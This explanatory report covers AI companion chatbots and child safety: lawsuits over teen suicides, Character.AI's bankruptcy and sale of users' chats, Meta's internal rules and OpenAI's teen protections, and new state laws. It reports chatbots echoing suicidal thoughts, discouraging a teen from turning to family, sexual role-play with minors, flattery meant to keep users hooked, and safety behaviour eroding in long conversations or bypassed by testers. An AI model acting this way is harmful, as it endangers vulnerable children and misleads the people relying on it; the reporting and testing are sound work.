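In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, by suicide earlier that year. She alleges that he became withdrawn within a month or two of starting to use the app, that he had trouble at school, and that doctors diagnosed him with anxiety and a mood disorder. According to her suit, he had sexual conversations with characters based on *Game of Thrones*. One of them encouraged him to give it all his attention and echoed his suicidal thoughts, and he was talking to it shortly before he died.

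Sewell's parents had restricted his internet access when he was younger and had warned him about bullies and predatory strangers. Like most parents then, they had never heard of AI companions. The older safeguards would not have caught the danger either, because they were designed to detect strangers, and Sewell was talking to a chatbot.

In September 2025 the parents of Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado, filed a similar suit. She had died by suicide in November 2023 after long conversations, some of them sexual, with several characters. *60 Minutes* reported that she had mentioned her intention to the app 55 times, and that it had not alerted her parents or sought other help for her.

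A company can reasonably defend missing a single remark, which may belong to a story, but missing 55 is much harder to excuse. Roblox built Sentinel to detect this kind of repetition in grooming, and years earlier Club Penguin's moderators had followed up with children who had suicidal thoughts. Character.AI received every message Juliana sent, and nobody else was in the conversation to report them.

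None of this proves that the chatbots caused either death. Children who are already struggling may be the most drawn to companions, and no court heard the evidence. On the day Garcia sued, nearly a year after Juliana's death, the company expressed sorrow and announced changes. These included a message directing users to a suicide prevention line and a notice after an hour of use.

### Is a chatbot's reply protected speech?

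Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss Garcia's suit on free speech grounds. It compared its characters' output to dialogue in films and video games, which the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects, and argued that users have a right to receive that output.

In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of the case go ahead. She accepted that the company could assert its users' rights, but she was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that the model's output was speech, because in her view the company hadn't explained why words strung together by a language model should count. She also allowed claims that treated the app as a defective product, as long as they concerned its design and not the ideas its characters expressed.

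The alleged design defects included the failure to confirm users' ages. In 2008, an appeals court had rejected almost the same complaint against MySpace under Section 230. Character.AI had a weaker Section 230 defense because its own model wrote the messages that allegedly caused the harm.

Kentucky argues that Section 230 can't apply because the company's system produces the replies. A partial counterargument is that users wrote the names, descriptions and sample dialogue of many characters, so some of what those characters do comes from users. But the model still composes each reply, and the company trains the model and sets its filters.

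Judge Conway's ruling was an early decision by one trial judge, and no higher court reviewed it. Character.AI and Google settled with several families, including Garcia's, in January 2026 (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*), but didn't publish the terms. The settlements ended the families' litigation, but they also meant that no jury saw Character.AI's internal documents, unlike in New Mexico's case against Meta, where a jury saw Meta's.

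### Kentucky sues

On 8 January 2026 Kentucky became the first state to sue Character Technologies, and by October it was still the only one. The state accuses the company and both founders of deceiving consumers and selling a dangerous product to children. Many of the chats quoted in the complaint are blacked out in the public copy, so outsiders can't judge them.

The case against the founders rests on what they knew. Both had worked on LaMDA, a conversational model that Google decided not to release. Kentucky alleges that Google held it back over safety concerns and that the founders left to sell something similar. In a 2023 interview, Shazeer said that large companies worried about launching products that could say anything and that a startup could move faster. He also described the work as an experiment in which people try things and see what happens.

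Shazeer's remarks show that he understood the product was unpredictable. They are weaker evidence that he foresaw harm to children in particular. Kentucky will need more than interviews to prove that he did, whereas New Mexico had Meta's internal documents.

### The end of open-ended chat for minors

On 29 October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would fully bar users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its chatbots by 25 November. Until then minors could chat for up to two hours a day, a limit the company would lower over the following weeks (Fortune, 2025). The company cited regulators' questions about what teenagers might encounter. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) also mentions pressure from lawmakers and a series of lawsuits.

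The taper gave children who depended on a character some time to adjust, which Habbo's sudden mute had not done. It also gave offenders no excuse to ask for contact details, whereas MSN's notice period had given them one. Many children were still unhappy, Tom Jones reported in *Teens are upset that they can't speak to Character.AI chatbots anymore* (Sherwood News).

Announcing the ban four weeks ahead also gave teenagers time to open accounts with an earlier birth date. The company therefore announced software to sort users into age groups. Child safety advocates praised the ban but had doubts about the age checks, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025).

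About ten weeks after the announcement, Kentucky alleged that children could still reach open-ended chat by entering a false birth date. *60 Minutes* researchers had also logged in that way since the announcement. Children still had a reason to lie about their age, because those who passed for adults regained full access.

Giella (2026) reports in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that Character.AI called its measures "extraordinary steps" and said they were in many respects more conservative than its peers'. Closing its main feature to every declared minor was a bigger step than most of its competitors had taken. In 2026 the company added more support for users who expressed thoughts of self-harm and began monitoring conversations more closely.

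The states had three objections to the ban, which they put to the bankruptcy court in October 2026:

- It applied only to users whom the company correctly identified as minors, and they could get round it.
- It didn't cover Stories, a feature in which users choose characters and a scenario and the model writes what happens.
- It was voluntary, so the company or a later owner could withdraw it at any time.

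In Stories, as in menu chat, the child mostly chooses instead of typing freely. But Toontown's menus limited everybody to phrases that Disney's staff had written, while Stories limits only the child and lets the model write the rest. Kentucky alleges that the results included explicit relationships and violence. The feature probably reduces the risk of dependence, because a child watching a story isn't confiding in anyone, but it does less to prevent unsuitable content.

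The third objection proved the most important. Several states said they "could not reach agreement" with the company on safety terms before it went bankrupt. No state had an agreement with Character.AI like the one Mississippi reached with Roblox.

It isn't known how many teenagers stopped using companions after the ban and how many moved to another app, as happened after earlier closures.

### Why did the company run out of money?

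Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Its chief executive, Colin Adams, described its finances in a court declaration. The news site 404 Media reported the figures, and Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) collects them.

| Item | Average or level per month |
|---|---|
| Compute, 2024 | $13.8m |
| Compute, 2025 | $10m |
| Compute, January–August 2026 | $7.0m |
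| Salaries and benefits, January–August 2026 | $2.5m |
| Subscription revenue at its peak | $2.8m |
| Revenue from all sources at its peak | $5.3m |
| Loss, August 2026 | $8–9m |

Compute here means the rented computing power that runs the models. The two 2026 averages come from eight-month totals of $56.1 million for compute and $19.7 million for pay, or about $9.5 million a month combined. Even if revenue had stayed at its peak, the company would have lost about $4.2 million a month before legal fees, rent and other expenses.

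These figures put a rough upper limit on what the lawsuits cost. With a monthly loss of $8.5 million and $9.5 million spent on compute and pay, at most about $4.3 million a month went to everything else, including legal bills, assuming peak revenue. Legal bills can therefore explain at most about half of the monthly loss, and probably a good deal less. The calculation is approximate because it mixes eight-month averages with one month's loss and may leave out settlement payments. It is consistent with the company's statement to the court, reported in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026), that legal costs contributed but the business was unsustainable even without them.

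The ban on minors explains even less of the loss. Declared minors held about a tenth of American accounts. If they had brought in a tenth of peak revenue, losing them would have cost about $0.5 million a month. Even if they had brought in three-tenths, losing them would have cost $1.6 million a month, less than a fifth of the loss.

The ban may have saved money. In 2025, users spent about 2 billion minutes a month chatting with the characters, which cost $10 million a month in computing, or roughly half a cent a minute. With 20 million users, that was 50 cents per user per month, while peak revenue was about 27 cents. On those averages, each user who left reduced the loss, unless teenagers brought in unusually high revenue or the company had already committed to paying for the computing power.

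Character.AI needed users to become attached enough to subscribe or watch advertisements, but a free user who talked all night cost the company money. At half a cent a minute, even a subscriber paying $9.99 a month would use up the whole fee after about 33 hours. This complicates the usual charge that companion makers profit from every additional minute. On Roblox, by contrast, extra conversation costs the company little and encourages players to spend.

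The company cut its compute costs by renting cheaper chips and adapting freely available models instead of building its own. It introduced advertising in the app in mid-2025 and in-app purchases in early 2026. These measures fell far short of closing the gap between its costs and revenue.

But many AI companies lose money and stay open because investors keep funding them. Investors put $150 million into Character.AI in 2023 at a $1 billion valuation. Lawsuits over children's deaths, a state prosecution of the founders' conduct and unfinished investigations elsewhere would make investors hesitate to put in more. Adams also said that many employees had left because they doubted the company would survive. Compute was the main cause of the losses, and the legal trouble probably made it harder to find investors to cover them. The company has offered no evidence on how many investors it approached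 or why they refused.

*An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company's own public explanation, put legal and regulatory "headwinds" ahead of operational ones. That order suits a failing company, which has a reason to blame regulation for a commercial failure.

### The sale

The company wanted the court's permission to sell its business and warned that it would shut the platform down if no suitable buyer appeared. Disney, which in 2025 had ordered the company to remove Disney characters, had already agreed to pay $20 million for a licence to some of the technology. The licence didn't include the app or its users' chats, so the company looked for a buyer for those.

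Two days after the filing, 39 states and the District of Columbia set out conditions for any buyer. These included age checks that go beyond a declared birth date, limits on minors' open-ended chat, crisis safeguards, and the removal of characters posing as therapists, doctors or lawyers. The states also wanted users to be able to delete their data before any sale, and a ban on training models on chats in ways users had not agreed to. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) described the existing restrictions as incomplete and reversible by a buyer.

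Brendan Shannon, the Delaware bankruptcy judge, indicated on 30 October that he would overrule the states' objections to the bidding rules. The standard contract the company then offered to bidders contained none of the states' nine conditions, according to Rijo's (2026) *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*.

The first bidder for the app was Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which offered $10 million. It was registered in Delaware one day before the company selected it on 14 November. The company asked to keep the bidder's financial backer secret, arguing that disclosure could expose the backer's investment strategy. Judge Shannon required the company to name the backer, which was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

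In the contract that Smirks and Pangs signed on 16 November, Character Technologies made statements about users' consent, age checks and minors. Those statements expire when the sale closes, and the buyer made no promises of its own about privacy or safety after that (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*). The contract also required a court order that would let the chats move without fresh consent, protect the buyer from claims over earlier conversations, and impose no duties the buyer hadn't accepted.

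By 24 November the coalition had grown to 42 attorneys general, who asked the court to reject these terms. According to Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, they objected mainly to the transfer of private chats, along with internet addresses, location data and the risk scores the company had given to users it flagged. A child's remarks to a "therapist" character could do more harm in the wrong hands than the identity documents in the Discord leak because, unlike the documents, the remarks cannot be replaced.

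The states argue that the company had told users it did not sell personal information, a point that Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026) takes from California's announcement. The company replies that it is selling a working service whose users want to keep their accounts, not a database to a data dealer. This reply has some merit, since a buyer who runs the app needs the chats, and Bot Mutiny points out that Character.AI's privacy policy never promised not to transfer them. But the reply would be stronger if the contract had limited the buyer to running the app.

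Bryan Jones argued for pausing the sale until the court knew whether the company had been entitled to collect the data. A month's delay could have cost $8–9 million, about a third of the cash eventually paid for the app.

Smirks and Pangs won the auction on 1 December with $24.7 million in cash, plus other consideration that took the total above $32 million. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that a rival, Immersive Holdings, will be next in line if the deal fails. Disney won its licence for $20 million. Together, the bids came to about a twentieth of the company's 2023 valuation.

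The company made one significant concession in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), announcing that the buyer will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. This covers declared minors, but it depends on the same birth dates that caused the trouble in 2022. The accounts and chats of children who claimed to be adults, and whom the company's later checks missed, will go to the buyer as those of adults. If such children held even a tenth of the supposedly adult accounts, there would be nearly two million of these children.

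The company also said in a press release that the buyer was committed to keeping its safety and privacy standards, but the contract signed in November did not require this. Judge Shannon will hear the case for the sale on 7 and 8 December, and the company hopes to complete the sale around the end of the month. He could add conditions to his order, but the contract lets the buyer insist on an order without new obligations, so the buyer might withdraw if the order is strict. State laws on companion chatbots would apply to any owner who offers the service in those states. Unless an order or settlement includes the ban on open-ended chat for minors, the new owner could decide whether to keep it.

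## What have Meta, OpenAI and other companion makers done?

Character.AI had little to sell besides its companions, while Meta and OpenAI offer chatbots as part of much larger businesses and have had the money for human reviewers, parental controls and software that guesses users' ages. The two companies added most of these protections only after a news report, a lawsuit or a regulator's order.

### What Meta allowed its chatbots to say

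Meta has a general assistant, Meta AI, and a set of AI characters with names and personalities. Its child safety staff objected to parts of the plan for the companions it released in early 2024. Their messages became public in January 2026, when New Mexico filed them in its case against the company, according to *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026), a Reuters report carried by DZRH News.

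Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, wrote that a product that offered adults romantic characters under 18 was neither advisable nor defensible. Antigone Davis, the head of global safety, agreed because "it sexualizes minors". Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, worried that sexual conversation could become teenagers' main use of the companions. In March 2024 an employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard" for a way for parents to turn the chatbots off. The generative AI managers had refused, citing a decision by Mark Zuckerberg.

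New Mexico argues that the messages show Zuckerberg rejecting reasonable protections. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, called them cherry-picked and said they show Zuckerberg wanting explicit chatbots kept from younger users. Both readings have some support. One message relays his view that chatbots should not be sexually explicit with "at least younger teens", which leaves it unclear whether he wanted the same limit for 16- and 17-year-olds. According to a meeting summary, he also asked for less restrictive rules than those proposed. Zuckerberg wrote none of the messages, so they are second-hand evidence of what he decided. The delay is easier to establish, since staff had asked for an off-switch by March 2024 and Meta announced one 19 months later.

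In August 2025, Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which told staff and contractors which replies to treat as acceptable when they built and trained the company's chatbots. Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, another reprint of the Reuters story, quotes a rule that let a chatbot "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". The standards did forbid describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Meta deleted the passages on flirting and romantic role-play with children after Reuters asked about them, but declined to share the revised document.

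Stone said the examples were mistakes that contradicted Meta's policies, but the 200-page document recorded that Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved it. The *Wall Street Journal* had also reported in April 2025 that Meta's chatbots engaged in sexual role-play with users of all ages, and Stone admitted that Meta had enforced its policies inconsistently. A bad rule used in training can affect every conversation the model has afterwards, many more than one moderator with poor judgement would read.

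One example in the document involved an eight-year-old, although Meta's minimum age is 13. Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, raised this contradiction in a letter his office published in September 2025. He also repeated a request, first made in 2023, that Meta keep minors off its chatbots altogether. COPPA gave Meta a reason to avoid knowing about users that young, but its staff had written sample replies for them.

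### What Meta changed

Two months after the Reuters report, Instagram head Adam Mosseri and Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, announced the parental controls in *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (2025). They said parents would be able to block particular characters, turn off one-on-one chats with all characters, and see the subjects their children raised. Meta already let teenagers talk only to a limited group of characters, about subjects such as sport and hobbies.

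Before those controls arrived, Meta went further and said on 23 January 2026 that it would stop teenagers worldwide from using its AI characters until a new version was ready. New Mexico's documents became public three days later, and the trial was due the following month. Meta said the pause was to build a better product, which may be true, but the company also had a strong reason to want the characters gone before a jury heard about them.

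Meta's pause resembles Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat, but Meta called the pause temporary and still lets teenagers use its general assistant, Meta AI. A lonely 14-year-old can therefore still confide in Meta AI, though Meta says it has trained the assistant not to have romantic or sexual conversations with teenagers.

In April 2026 Meta began showing supervising parents the topics of their teenagers' AI chats from the past week. Meta's *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI* (2026) lists headings such as School, Entertainment, and Health and Wellbeing, with narrower categories such as mental health beneath them. Parents can't read the conversations, which protects a teenager who wants to ask about something embarrassing. But the harms that companions cause often come from how the chatbot talks, and topic headings reveal little about that. If a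 teenager spent a week role-playing a love story based on a television series, the chats might appear under Entertainment.

Meta at first let parents see only chats inside Facebook, Messenger and Instagram. It extended supervision to its separate AI app on 5 October (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app*).

The alerts that Meta introduced in July are more useful for children in danger. Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026) describes how they work:

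1. A dedicated AI system looks for chats that suggest a teenager may be at risk of suicide or self-harm, including subtle references.
2. A person reviews every chat the system flags.
3. If the teenager's intention is unclear, Meta alerts the parent anyway, along with advice on how to raise the subject.

Meta accepts that some parents will get a frightening message for no reason, though human review should make this less common. Meta took much less care with its reports of child sexual exploitation in New Mexico, most of which reached the police before anyone at the company had looked at them.

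Meta was also building a way to contact emergency services when a chat suggests an imminent risk of suicide. It already does this for public posts, and made more than 19,000 referrals in 2025. The parent alerts reach only parents who have turned supervision on, so contacting emergency services could help children whose parents haven't. It may also be better than alerting a parent when the danger is at home. Meta said the number of American teenagers under supervision had more than doubled in a year but didn't give the figure.

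All of this depends on knowing who is a teenager. For years Instagram accepted the birth date users entered without checking it. Meta's software now looks for users who seem to be 13 to 17 and moves them to a teen account even if they signed up as adults, and the company extended it worldwide in November 2026, according to MobileSyrup's *Meta AI age detection feature is going global* (2026).

Meta also tells parents that its assistant's replies to teenagers should not feel out of place in a film for ages 13 and over. It had to amend its announcements after an agreement with the Motion Picture Association, which runs American film ratings and had no part in Meta's system. The comparison is reassuring but weak, because a ratings board can watch a whole film before rating it, while a chatbot writes each reply during the conversation.

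### OpenAI and the Raine family

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 as a general assistant and did not check users' ages. Italy's data protection authority suspended it the following March, partly because of this. The service returned a month later, after OpenAI added an age question for users in Italy.

In August 2025, Matt and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who died by suicide that April after long conversations with ChatGPT. They allege that the chatbot discouraged him from turning to his family and that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but nobody stepped in. If that is right, OpenAI failed in the same way that Character.AI allegedly failed Juliana Peralta, by not acting on warning signs it had received.

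Edwards (2025) reports in *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”* that OpenAI published a response, *Helping people when they need it most*, on the day the news broke. In it, OpenAI admitted that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grew longer. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentioned intent but, many messages later, give an answer that broke its own rules.

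A language model bases each reply on the conversation so far. Early on, little in the conversation competes with its safety training. After hundreds of messages, the established tone and story also shape its replies, and their influence can outweigh the training. Unlike Roblox's older filters, ChatGPT had much of the conversation available, but the length of the conversation made its replies less safe. The children most at risk from a companion are likely to have the longest conversations, and so to be the most exposed to this weakness.

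That autumn, OpenAI reported that the share of replies meeting its standard had risen from 77% to 91% in conversations about suicide and from 50% to 97% in those involving emotional dependence, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. Outside experts reviewed more than 1,800 replies. OpenAI also said the model was over 95% reliable in long, difficult conversations.

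The 95% figure is much more reassuring if it counts whole conversations than if it counts individual replies. If 95% of individual replies were acceptable and mistakes were independent, a conversation with 20 risky moments would contain at least one bad reply about 64% of the time. In either case, OpenAI set the test and the standard itself, and it has since replaced the model. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), published in May, announced more work on the same weakness, which concerns risk that builds up over time through subtle cues.

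OpenAI has had a commercial reason to encourage long conversations too. The Decoder cites a leaked strategy paper from January 2025 that counted interactions with real people among ChatGPT's competitors.

### A separate ChatGPT for teenagers

OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025 and later added software that predicts a user's age. On 18 August 2026 it combined these in ChatGPT for Teens. The company places users there automatically if they give an age from 13 to 17 or its software estimates that they are under 18 (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026).

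ChatGPT's version for teenagers is more cautious about sexual or romantic role-play, graphic violence, dangerous challenges and extreme dieting, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*. Parents with linked accounts can set quiet hours and switch off features such as voice and saved memories.

Linked parents also receive warnings about possible self-harm, and OpenAI has added warnings about eating disorders and violent threats. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s* reports that full-time employees review each flagged conversation first, and that the company aims to tell the parent within an hour of the message, which is ambitious for human review. These warnings show that Character.AI could technically have told Juliana's parents, although OpenAI can afford reviewers that a failing start-up couldn't.

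Age prediction estimates users' ages from how they use their accounts, so it doesn't require everyone to provide a passport or face scan. But it can mistake adults for minors and minors for adults, and OpenAI acknowledges that its automated systems can make mistakes. The table compares two settings of the same hypothetical software, assuming that 100,000 of every million users are under 18.

| Illustrative setting | Teenagers left in the adult version | Adults placed in the teenage version |
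|---|---|---|
| Misses 10% of teenagers and misjudges 5% of adults | 10,000 | 45,000 |
| Misses 5% of teenagers and misjudges 15% of adults | 5,000 | 135,000 |

The second setting halves the number of unprotected teenagers, but adults then outnumber teenagers in the version meant for teenagers. OpenAI has said it prefers to treat a user as under 18 when in doubt. This is safer, but many adults must then prove their age, which annoys them and carries the privacy risks that the Discord leak exposed. The software also has little behaviour to analyse when an account is new.

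### The states sue OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. The eight filed separately in their own courts, but they share lawyers and their complaints contain long identical passages, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) notes that all but Arizona have Republican attorneys general and that the group is much smaller than the 42 attorneys general who sued Meta in 2023.

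The states mainly accuse OpenAI of deception. They say it told parents and the public that ChatGPT was safe while the chatbot was encouraging suicide and violence, giving dangerous medical advice and feeding delusions. They say the app's 12+ and 13+ age classifications were part of the deception. They also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent or adequate steps to find out which users were children, a COPPA complaint that earlier platforms also faced.

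Arizona's complaint comes closest to describing grooming. It alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from sharing it with parents, friends or the authorities (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). The states also argue that OpenAI made the chatbot flattering and gave it imitation emotions to keep people using it.

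OpenAI answered that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many competitors lack, and that no system can be perfect. It said it wanted rules for the whole industry, "not just one company". That is a reasonable request, since a teenager who finds ChatGPT too strict can open another app, but it doesn't address the claim that OpenAI misled parents about its own app.

OpenAI also said that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT do so for learning, information or productivity, and that the average teenager spends under 15 minutes a day on it. Even if both figures are true, some teenagers could still be seriously harmed. If 99 teenagers spent 12 minutes a day on ChatGPT and one spent five hours, the average would be just under 15 minutes. A teenager who does homework with ChatGPT can also confide in it at night, as the Raines say Adam did. The figures better support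 the claim that most teenagers are not in trouble, which the states don't need to deny.

On 23 October, Texas sued OpenAI and named its chief executive, Sam Altman, personally. The petition has one count under the state's consumer law and one under its law on protecting children online. It alleges that OpenAI offered unsuitable content without adequate age verification and that ChatGPT pretends to have human feelings to win users' trust, according to Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT* (2026).

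Texas is seeking the most drastic remedy so far. The attorney general, Ken Paxton, asked the court to make OpenAI block minors from ChatGPT and to have a court-appointed evaluator approve each new model (Klibanoff, 2026, *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*). Blocking minors would remove the homework help along with the danger, and in the Aura study, children's most common use of chatbots by far was as a tool. OpenAI would also have to establish the age of every Texan who uses the service.

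Paxton was running for the US Senate at the time, with money from Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with OpenAI. Klibanoff notes that Texas has taken no action over Grok, xAI's chatbot, which has been criticised for letting users make sexual images from photographs of real people, including children. California's attorney general opened an investigation into that in January 2026. Paxton's motives make his choice of target look less like a judgement about which chatbot is most dangerous to children, but they have no bearing on whether the allegations against OpenAI are true. In the previous year he had also sued or settled with Meta, TikTok, Snapchat and Roblox.

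### Replika and the Italian regulator

Replika is much smaller than ChatGPT, but a regulator examined its treatment of children years before the American lawsuits. Luka, a San Francisco company, launched it in 2017 as an artificial friend, and many adults used it for romantic and sexual conversation.

In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the maker of Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data. The app asked new users for a name, an email address and their gender, but did not check their age. It did not block users even when they said they were children. The authority also found that the chatbot's replies were often unsuitable for children and emotionally vulnerable people.

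This was a privacy case, like COPPA cases in the United States. European law requires a company to have a legal basis for processing someone's data, such as a contract or consent. The authority reasoned that Luka could not rely on a contract with children because Italian law does not let them make one. The authority could therefore act quickly, without showing that the app had harmed any particular child.

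Luka added an age gate, and the authority let the service resume on conditions. In 2025, two years after its first order, the authority fined Luka €5 million for violations it had found in 2023. Luka said it excluded minors from Replika, but the authority judged the newer age check still inadequate. It also opened a separate inquiry into how Luka trained its model.

The case reached companions early because Italy's regulator did not wait for a death before acting, and its order applied to the whole country at once. But Luka is a small American company, €5 million is a modest fine for two years of weak checks, and the order protected nobody outside Italy.

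### xAI's animated companions

xAI added animated companions to the Grok app in July 2025, long after the deaths of Sewell Setzer and Juliana Peralta and two months before Juliana's parents sued. The best known, Ani, is a young woman drawn in the style of Japanese animation who flirts, acts as the user's girlfriend and becomes more sexual as the user's relationship score rises. Apple's App Store listed Grok at the time as suitable for ages 12 and over.

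Apple works out an app's rating from the developer's answers to a questionnaire. The rating has the same weakness as an age gate, because it largely depends on answers from someone with an interest in the result. Parents may reasonably read it as Apple's own judgement. The states' complaint about ChatGPT's 12+ label is based on the same confusion, though the mismatch between product and rating was far clearer for Ani than for a general assistant.

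Grok also has an optional Kids Mode that is meant to filter replies. It protects children only if their parents know about it and the filter works.

### What testers posing as teenagers found

Several groups have run teen-persona tests, in which adult researchers pose as minors and record what the product says to them.

In the most recent assessment, Common Sense Media tested Grok with teen accounts on its app, its website and X between November 2025 and 22 January 2026. It reported that Grok did not verify ages and did not seem to pick up clues that a user was a teenager. It also reported that Grok's companions engaged in erotic role-play and that Grok produced sexually violent language even in Kids Mode. The findings don't include an overall failure rate, so they are strong evidence that Kids Mode could fail but weaker evidence of how often it did.

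In August 2025 the same organisation rated Meta AI an "unacceptable risk" to teenagers. According to *AI Agents Child Safety Sparks Laws and Lawsuits* (Mills, 2026), the assistant had failed to respond properly in crises and tended to retain dangerous details and reinforce them later. Memory is a selling point in a companion because users like not having to repeat themselves, but it becomes a hazard when the companion remembers a teenager's plan to stop eating.

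The most quoted number comes from *Fake Friend*, published the same month by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. Its researchers posed as 13-year-olds asking ChatGPT about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. They then sent 60 prompts through OpenAI's interface for software developers (its API), and 53% of the 1,200 replies contained harmful content. As with ParentsTogether Action's test of Character.AI, this is not the rate an ordinary teenager would encounter. The API also carries no account age, so the figure reflects the model's general behaviour more than any protection OpenAI gave teenagers. The study does show that refusals were often easy to get around.

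Meta called the *Wall Street Journal*'s April 2025 tests of its chatbots manufactured. That is a fair objection to any persona test, but Meta's own rules, which Reuters obtained four months later, permitted romantic conversation with children. The testers therefore had not needed to push the chatbots far outside those rules.

These tests of Meta AI and ChatGPT came before Meta paused its characters and before ChatGPT for Teens, so they can't establish whether those changes work. Repeating a fixed set of prompts, such as the 500 in CAREBench, on teen accounts after each major release would take little effort and make the results comparable.

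### How the companies compare

| Product | How it knows a user's age | Harmful replies to minors | Is an adult told of danger? | Main protections came |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta AI, late 2026 | Birth date, corrected by software | Stricter replies, with AI characters paused for teens | Yes, if a parent uses supervision | After the Reuters report |
| ChatGPT, late 2026 | Stated age, corrected by software | Separate teenage version | Yes, if a parent links accounts | After the Raines sued |
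| Replika, 2025 | Age gate that the regulator found inadequate | Company excludes minors | None reported | After Italy's order |
| Grok companions, January 2026 | The user's word | Kids Mode, which testers found unreliable | None reported | Still weak after a year of bad publicity for rivals |

Meta and OpenAI have moved furthest from the age gates of earlier platforms. They are also the companies whose internal rules or conversations became public in the most damaging detail. Their alerts improve on a report button because a child in distress doesn't have to press anything. But the alerts go to parents who have already set up supervision, who are probably the ones most likely to notice that something is wrong. Other teenagers depend on the age software identifying them as teenagers and on the model behaving well throughout long conversations.

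## Do the new laws address the old failures?

The first American law on AI companions took effect in New York in November 2025, and California's followed two months later. According to LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, 12 states had passed some kind of chatbot safety law by July 2026. That autumn, California and New York each added a second, much stricter law.

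Earlier chat services accepted whatever age a child typed, closed one feature while leaving another open, published their own safety figures, and could drop voluntary protections at any time. The questions for each new law are therefore whether it requires more than a declared age, whether it covers every feature a child can reach, whether anyone outside the company checks the results, and whether it binds a new owner.

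| Law | Main duties start | Who enforces it | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Online Safety Act (children's duties) | July 2025 | Ofcom | £18m or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater |
| New York's companion law (2025) | November 2025 | Attorney general | $15,000 a day |
| California's SB 243 (2025) | January 2026 | Injured users, by suing | $1,000 per violation, or actual losses if greater |
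| Australia's industry codes | March 2026 | eSafety | A$49.5m |
| New York's S. 9051-B (2026) | January 2027 | Attorney general | $25,000 per violation |
| California's Adam's Law, SB 1119 (2026) | July 2027 | Public prosecutors, and harmed children by suing | $15,000 per affected child |

The two 2025 American laws are mainly about suicide. The New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) requires companies offering AI companions to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts in users of any age and refer them to a crisis service. Companies must also remind users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a human. The law doesn't define an "expression" of self-harm, according to the legal news site Mondaq. California's SB 243 requires a similar protocol and, from July 2027, annual reports, according to the law firm Bass Berry.

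Character.AI had adopted similar measures in October 2024, and testers could still click past its crisis message.

### Does the law demand more than a declared age?

SB 243 gave extra protection only to users whom a company knew to be minors. This is close to the COPPA standard, which made it legally safer for general-audience services not to find out users' ages.

Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, removes this weakness. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026. The final text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) requires a company to either find out which users are under 18 or give everyone the protections meant for children.

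California's law relies mainly on a declared age. The company asks the phone's operating system or app store for the user's age bracket, which is based on the age someone entered when setting up the device. This is weaker than "mandatory age assurance", the sponsors' term for it in the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*. Asking for the age on the phone instead of in each app does help, because a child can't enter a new birth date for each app, and a parent often sets up a young child's phone. But most parents who knew their under-13s were joining Facebook helped them do it. The company must meet a stricter standard only when no bracket is available. That standard comes from an earlier California law and requires a reasonable determination that the user is not a minor.

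New York's new law deals with the age gate much more directly. Under New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), a company can accept a user's word that they are a minor, but not that they are an adult. Its age check must reasonably guard against circumvention, and it must offer more than one method, including at least one that doesn't use government documents or that keeps the user anonymous. The company can't give anyone the restricted features until it has checked their age.

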